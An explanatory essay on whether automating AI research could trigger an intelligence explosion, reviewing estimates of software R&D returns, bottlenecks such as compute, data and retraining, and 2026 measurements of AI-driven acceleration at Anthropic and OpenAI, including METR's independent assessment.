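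### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation. When software quality and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. If quality doubles every eight months and effort every twelve, r is 1.5.

The exponents in the 17-month example are averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill published with the research group Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The estimates cover computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers in each field each year, and software quality by using existing estimates of how fast each field had become more efficient. Those existing estimates gave only an average growth rate for each field, not yearly figures, so they had to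 assume steady progress.

Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest was for language models. The table below gives 90% credible intervals, meaning that r has a 90% chance of being inside each interval if the model and data are sound.

Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from earlier work by Epoch AI, described in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. They made their own rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large datasets improved by 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, so r is around 4. They advise readers not to put much trust in this estimate.

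| Field | r in Eth and Davidson | 90% interval in Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 0.727–2.094 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.380–2.708 |
| Language models | – | 1.069–3.212 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | – |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | – |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for language models lies entirely above it. The r of 0.7 in the nine-year example is well inside the interval for reinforcement learning and just below the one for computer vision. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months follows from average values, but the same data are compatible with progress that fades. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which reviews Epoch AI's earlier study, also concludes that the returns may be high enough for explosive growth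 but that the evidence is inconclusive.

The average λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never got in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that values above 1 are unrealistic. A single trend can't separate λ from β, and they hope that their ratio is more reliable than either exponent. If r is still 1.39 but λ is 1, nine doublings take 21 months instead of 17, so this error would change the timing only slightly.

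Changing the measure of research effort lowers the estimate of r more. Ho and Whitfill also used OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025, when the company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing a weight of two thirds, based on its share of research spending. Total input then grew about 3.2-fold a year while software quality roughly tripled, which puts r at about 0.96. Allowing for fixed computing power would lower r further.

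Eth and Davidson thought r could be up to twice as high once they included improvements made after a model's initial training, and perhaps twice as high again because better software also gives AI new abilities, so their best guess was 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical data come from a time when researchers had more and more computing power for experiments. These adjustments are informed guesses, and the final range extends well to either side of the threshold.

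### Errors in both directions

Growing computing power probably makes the estimates of r too high. Some software improvements work well only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings big gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. Crediting all of those gains to research overstates what research could achieve alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the efficiency of initial training has improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. For the same research effort, using the lower figure would cut r by more than half. The paper also suggests that the true error may be smaller, because researchers looked for methods that benefit from more computing power when they expected to get it. With fixed hardware, they would look for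 other methods.

Leaving out part of the progress makes estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training on a large body of data, but developers then improve the model with further training and with software that lets it use tools. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of threefold annual progress for initial training and another of tenfold for the entire process. These equal about 1.6 and 3.3 doublings a year, so including everything would roughly double r if research effort stayed the same.

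Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes both corrections and adds that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. That would weaken the case for an intelligence explosion if the data have to come from people. But Ho and Whitfill note that AI could also produce and check data itself, so the feedback loop might continue.

Counting papers (or authors, as Chan and colleagues describe the count) is a poor way to measure labour. A count of papers on language, for example, leaves out the computer vision work that inspired a technique language models depend on, but a wider count would include many papers that contributed nothing. Omitting research affects r only if that research grew at a different rate from the research that was counted. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, an estimate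 based on company inputs alone overstates the growth of effort and understates r, and the 0.96 for OpenAI should be higher.

Even with perfect data, the model would have another problem. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would multiply that number many times over within a few years. With an infinite number of researchers, the equation gives infinite progress immediately, although experiments would still take time to run. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that growth to infinity is harder to get than such models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without ever getting there. The exponents may also change during the explosion. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far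 away those are. Some limits are close. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers should run experiments, because further analysis of the historical data would add little. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of computing power and compare how many improvements each team finds. This would separate the effects of labour and computing power, which grew together in the past. Researchers could also test whether methods that work in small models work in large ones, and retrain models with old and new data to see how much of the progress came from data. Ho and Whitfill don't expect these experiments to settle everything, since testing a method at the largest scale requires a training run that only a few companies can afford.

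### Measuring the feedback in parts

The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet do. Cunningham and colleagues found a way to measure the feedback while people are still involved. They multiply three quantities:

1. the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort;
2. the percentage rise in research effort when AI becomes 1% more capable;
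3. the percentage rise in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

If the product is above 1, AI progress keeps accelerating even if the companies add no staff or hardware. The first quantity is the same as r. Chan and colleagues assume that E = kA, which means the other two quantities multiply to exactly 1, so r alone determines the outcome in their model.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. From these figures, they calculate that the feedback would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

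Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread evenly over those points is 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. The true figure is probably below 9%, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research depends on more than their labour.

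This is decent evidence that the feedback was too weak on average over that period, but much weaker evidence about the most recent models, because the benefit of each point has probably been rising. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. In a note for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors say the most uncertain part of the calculation is how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

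Even with a product above 1, AI might also improve too narrowly for a fast takeoff, because work on algorithms, like work in mathematics, gives AI quick feedback that many other fields lack. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one, though they acknowledge that a narrow system might discover methods that make AI better at everything.

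An r below 1 for software doesn't rule out acceleration, however, because feedback from the rest of the economy could make up the shortfall. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes the effects of automating research in other sectors and of higher economic output paying for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and only 5% of research automated in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, and six years is too slow for a fast takeoff.

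Better estimates depend largely on data that AI companies already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. There are no public figures for spending on running AI systems, which may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms haven't sped up to match, the return to research has fallen below 1. As a cheap substitute for experiments, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

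## Test the calculation against bottlenecks

The 17-month calculation counts researchers as the only input to research. AI companies also need computing power for experiments, time to train each new model, data to train it on and, for now, people to do the work that AI can't. All of these are limited, and how much each limit matters depends on how it affects the pace of progress.

Some limits would keep progress from accelerating by pushing r below 1. Other limits would slow every step by the same proportion. If each of the nine doublings in the 17-month example took 50% longer, they would take 26 months in total, and each would still be quicker than the one before. Still other limits would cap how much software could improve. If it could become at most 32 times better, progress would speed up for 14 months and then stop, possibly well beyond human level.

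### Computing power for experiments

When the number of chips is roughly fixed, extra researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power by choosing experiments more carefully and trying ideas on small models first. But they eventually have to test whether an idea works, which requires chips.

Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. The table shows how much total research effort grows when a company adds researchers but no computing power, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

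| σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with a million times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this means for self-improvement. If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating under the usual condition that r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher. If computing power makes up two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, r would have to exceed 3, which few of the estimates do. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that research gets easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because even a human team of fixed size would then produce an explosion.

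However, a ceiling on research effort can be high. With σ at 0.8, effort could still grow 16-fold, which might be enough for a fast takeoff even though the acceleration wouldn't last.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared wages with the price of renting chips, and staff numbers with the computing power each company used. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, they calculated a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can replace computing power quite easily.

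They then repeated the calculation, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ so much because experiments became more expensive while computing power became cheaper. If the price of computing power halves while the largest models come to need ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Companies kept paying for these experiments as they became more expensive relative to staff, which suggests that staff were a poor substitute for them.

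Neither figure is reliable. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant over the decade, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they change how they calculate the price of computing power. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. They point out that if the first version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer.

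The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict results in large models. If AI researchers learned to predict the results of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips would support many more useful tests. But some improvements only work at large scale. Although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) dismisses most other bottlenecks, it concedes that this one could very plausibly block an explosion.

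### Tasks AI can't yet do

Until AI can do all AI research, the part that people do could slow the rest. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI modelled this period in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In the model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of computing power.

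Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but research as a whole slows to the pace of the people doing the rest. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

To measure capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Human labour is a real bottleneck, but on Tadepalli's central assumptions it loosens quickly, because each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. If people were doing half of all research, they would be doing a fifth after one doubling and 8% after two. Unlimited AI labour could then multiply total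 research effort about 6-fold at the start, 62-fold after one doubling and 650-fold after two.

The returns to capability work out as:

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The natural logarithm of the time horizon grows by 1.93 a year, and 46% of that comes from better software. The 1.31 reflects how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. The 0.39 is 1 minus the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, and the 0.86 is the growth rate of research staff. Anything above 1 is fast enough, and Tadepalli gives the result as 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

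Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, so the returns are 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only capability improved fast enough in another 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. The typical capability result was 2.01, well below the 3.45 from the central assumptions, because those assumptions are towards the favourable end of the ranges.

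The 49% is the share of simulations in which an intelligence explosion occurred, given ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Different ranges would have given a different share, and Tadepalli says the figure is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, while all the other inputs together account for 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

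Published estimates of that rate differ enormously. Tadepalli combined four of them, and dividing each by the same growth in staff shows how much the result depends on which estimate is used.

| What researchers measured | Improvement per year | Returns to efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to run AI at a fixed score on hard science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
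| Computing power needed to train image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that work at any scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The measure in the top row is closest to what the model needs, because the cost of running AI determines how many AI researchers a company can run. But it is based on a few AI models over about 18 months. The last row shows how much weaker the case for an explosion could be if most improvements depend on ever larger training runs.

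The model behind the 49% also covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so neither training nor experiments can become a bottleneck. A shortage of computing power for experiments would make an explosion less likely than the simulations suggest. A rough correction is to divide by the 3.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's staff and computing power combined, which lowers the returns to efficiency from 1.07 to about 0.8. In the model, AI never takes over research completely, and AI that is better than any human at choosing what to investigate counts as merely more efficient at that task. Full automation or superhuman judgement could therefore make an explosion more likely than the simulations suggest.

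*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives a much lower threshold. In their model of the whole economy, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, and automating 8% doubles the long-run growth rate. They get these figures by assuming that slow human tasks can't hold back the rest of the economy, though they say such bottlenecks are important. Even past the threshold, growth could take many decades to become dramatic.

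Davidson and colleagues argue that automating new tasks fast enough could overcome the bottlenecks. Tadepalli's capability estimate supports this for AI research, where the share of human work has probably been shrinking fast enough, but not for the rest of the economy. Efficiency would still have to keep up.

### The time each round takes

In the standard equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company often has to train a new model before it can benefit. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the training run for a leading model at about three months. In the 17-month example, every doubling from the third onwards takes less time than that. If each of these needed its own three-month run, the nine doublings would take 29 months. Companies could shorten this by combining several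 doublings in one run.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the time taken by one round of the feedback loop the generation time. It determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote, a date before which the curve rises past every finite level. Suppose each round takes three months. Only four rounds fit into a year, and each can add only a finite amount. If software became 2 times better in the first round, then 4, 8 and 16 times better in the next three, it would end the year 1,024 times better than it began. This is faster than exponential growth, because the growth rate keeps rising, but the curve would never reach an asymptote.

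An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to approach zero quickly. If the rounds take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, all of them finish within six months. If they instead take 3 months, then a half, a third, a quarter of that and so on, the total time has no limit. A company would complete 30 rounds in the first year and about 1,670 by the end of the second, but never infinitely many. Once the rounds do shrink fast enough, even adding the same small improvement each time produces an asymptote.

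The usual equation leaves out this possibility, because any faster-than-exponential growth in it leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching an asymptote, even without separate rounds. For example, if dA/dt = A × log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows doubly exponentially. This class of growth is narrow in continuous models, but it becomes the normal case when each round has a minimum length.

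Each round of AI improvement seems likely to have a minimum duration. Ord notes that some feedback loops take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that gives it tools, but these account for only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Designing better training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI took over the research, settle into steady exponential growth at machine speed, and eventually level off.

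This is a good argument against models that predict infinite progress, but a poor one against a fast takeoff, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Ord also points out that measurements over a limited period can't show whether an asymptote lies ahead, which depends on what happens at levels nobody has reached.

Forethought estimated the delay from training in two ways. One is a simple calculation in which software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises that to six, because the company uses one doubling to make training twice as fast, so the delay is about 20%.

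A second model, in which full automation arrives while training still takes 100 days, gives a much longer delay. The delay is the number of months until software quality becomes infinite, which can't really happen, but comparing the columns is still useful.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with 30-day initial run | Months with 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
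| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the 17-month example, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings, closest to the middle row. The delay is shorter if companies shorten their training runs before AI takes over all the research, as they might if automation is gradual. It is also shorter if much of the progress comes from running existing models more efficiently, giving them better tools or training them further. But Forethought assumes that using more chips in parallel can speed up training. If it can't, the delay could be much longer.

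### Data and the end of human examples

AI companies have improved their models partly by collecting more and better data from people. They filter internet data, pay experts for step-by-step demonstrations, and build practice tasks from software that people have written. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have no better human examples to copy.

Forethought argues that the amount of data is not the main problem, since part of software progress is getting the same abilities from less data, and a company can reuse the same data in many experiments. Data quality is a harder problem because once AI matches the best humans, it would have to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by inventing problems whose answers it can check. This is possible, but it uses scarce computing power.

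A related problem is that AI would lack training data about its own inventions. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles and programs written by people. If AI replaced the transformer, nobody would have written anything about the replacement. AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn something well, so it could fall below human level at using a method it had invented. It could generate the missing examples, but doing so would take resources.

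Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it, because they would lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. That assumption is the weak point of the argument. If they added 50% to each step, 17 months would become 26. But each doubling in that example takes 76% as long as the last, so if the factor lengthening each step grew by about a third with every doubling, it would cancel the acceleration. Nobody has measured whether good data gets harder to make at that rate. In some fields, companies already use data close to the level of top experts, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

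The need for data could also delay a full takeoff after an intelligence explosion. AI that is superhuman only at AI research still has to learn thousands of other jobs. Forethought expects it to invent a way of learning from few examples, and notes that methods of learning transfer better than particular skills. For example, the method used to train a chess program can also train a Go program, even though the chess program can't play Go. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in that job. But many companies would refuse to share such data, and Forethought guesses that automating most work in competitive industries would take up to a year after the explosion. A takeoff that would otherwise take a few months would then take more than a year, even if nothing slowed the research.

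### How many researchers can work at once

In the standard equation with λ at 0.7, a million times as many researchers make progress 16,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. However many engineers worked on a robot factory with today's tools, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make a change, test it and learn from the result before making the next one.

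In AI research, many computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten an experiment with many steps that must run in order. A million researchers also have to share and combine what they learn and avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell therefore adds a quantity to the model for how quickly technology raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time.

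If that number grows at least as fast as the AI workforce, the standard result still holds. If it grows faster than the technology as a whole but more slowly than the workforce, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, full automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. An r above 1 is then necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

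Unlike people, AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share every result immediately, so switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time gain. Each AI researcher could also become more capable, which would speed up research without adding more researchers. But copies of one model tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

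Nobody knows how fast the useful number of AI researchers can grow. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. This would show how many agents can work on the problem before extra ones begin to repeat the others' work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

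In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become central to AI research, but thinks friction will keep the feedback from amplifying itself, so that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. AI agents are good at improving one measure at a time, such as a model's prediction error, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance.

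Lambert follows this work closely, and the description is plausible. AI's success in mathematics doesn't refute it, because a proof checker also gives a single clear verdict. But the conclusion about speed doesn't follow. Friction that wastes half of every agent's work slows progress without changing whether it accelerates. To keep progress linear, the waste would have to grow with each improvement in AI. Lambert says that it does, but supports this mostly with examples and with the observation that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, which is weak evidence about how well AI agents can coordinate.

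### Limits further up

Ord lists several limits that might stop self-improvement: the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, the available training data, or some flaw in the AI that starts the process. Any of these could end an explosion long before AI reached the limits of intelligence, but it would prevent a takeoff only if it were close to human level. A limit at a thousand times today's efficiency wouldn't affect the 17-month example, which ends at 512 times, though it could greatly affect what AI can eventually do.

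A staff note from METR (2026) considers limits on data, training, experiments and the computing power that runs AI, and judges that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of them. That is a fair assessment of each limit, but together they could still make it likely that at least one prevents an explosion. If four bottlenecks each had a 25% chance of preventing it, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 68%. If all four were the same bottleneck, the figure would be 25%. The true figure is probably in between, because the limits on experiments, training time and parallel work all depend partly on how many chips are available and how fast they are.

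## Read the measurements from inside AI companies

The balance between these feedbacks and bottlenecks can only be observed inside the companies that develop leading AI models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on how much AI helps their researchers, and most of these figures rose steeply. But most of them measure how much work AI does, while a takeoff depends on how much that work speeds up AI progress.

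### Eight times the code

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times what engineers used to write, but they probably weren't typing more than before. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes some lines Claude wrote that its method fails to credit, and others produced by automatic tools.

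Anthropic also says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. To see why, suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. Each finding takes 20 hours of programming, which produces 1,000 lines of code, and 20 hours of choosing what to test and interpreting the results. AI then makes the programming eight times as fast.

| | Hours programming | Hours choosing and interpreting | Lines per week | Findings per week |
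|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 1 |
| With AI, same timetable | 20 | 20 | 8,000 | 1 |
| With AI, better timetable | 4.4 | 35.6 | 1,778 | 1.78 |

A researcher who keeps the old timetable writes eight times as much code but produces no more findings. Moving the spare hours to the other task increases findings by 78%. Even if programming took no time, the maximum would be two findings a week.

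Writing more code can partly substitute for choosing well. A researcher who can't tell which of eight ideas is best can have AI program all eight, if there is enough computing power to test them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to Anthropic's figure and concluded that coding agents alone make its researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful because people take on less important work when code is easy to produce. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but without AI nobody would have spent four years on them. Anthropic has also found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes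 it.

The share of research that AI can run is a more relevant measure than the number of lines of code it writes. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction while people supervise. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so many trivial tasks can't inflate the result as they can a count of lines. However, Claude supplies some of the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

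The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26% of the work took no human time, and AI gave no help with the rest, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, people would also have to do the other 74% about one and a half times as fast. And the share can jump when Claude becomes able to do many tasks of similar difficulty at around the same time, so a rise from 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times better.

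### What researchers think the help is worth

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and their median answer was that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains that the claim, taken literally, means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely at the time.

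People seem to notice time saved more than value added. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that month and judged that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, coarse questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

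OpenAI asked people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to the best AI agents. The median answer among 101 people was 40%. If a team 60% as large with agents is as good as the full team without them, agents multiply each person's contribution by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. The trade is hypothetical, but the implied gain is well below fourfold. At the high end, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff informally put their gain from unreleased models at about twelvefold. With estimates running from 1.4 to 12, we can't tell whether the feedback is strong enough for a takeoff.

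### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an attempt by outsiders to measure the speed of progress directly. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

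They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its models' scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5–2.8).

The interval covers only statistical error within one method of analysis. Other methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

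The index itself is another source of doubt. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that no scale of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. If points near the top of an index stand for smaller improvements than points lower down, scores can rise faster without models improving faster. Tests can also hide improvement. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic admitted in August that its most concrete tests were "saturating", meaning that models already score too well for further gains to show. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of its own, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained their models hardest.

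Much also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at the Mythos model, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Adding recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a single jump a much poorer fit.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, an overall figure of 1.9 means that AI alone raises the pace 1.7-fold, and 1.4 means 1.3-fold. METR had no controlled experiment to measure AI's share. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model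 training without people, though researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. The redacted material includes details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, which outsiders would need to work out whether r is above 1. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that finding on trust. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

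There are reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. It disclosed the redactions, as well as a job offer from Anthropic that one team member had declined. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's staff hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

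Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold, so small differences matter when estimates are close to two. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. None of the published data is precise enough to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1.

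### Why the same models look weaker at real work

METR's time horizons suggest that AI can already do long pieces of research work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated them on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

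Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam uses models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their time horizons on METR's tasks, then compares these estimates with what OpenAI and Google report about tasks inside their own companies. For the same models at 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

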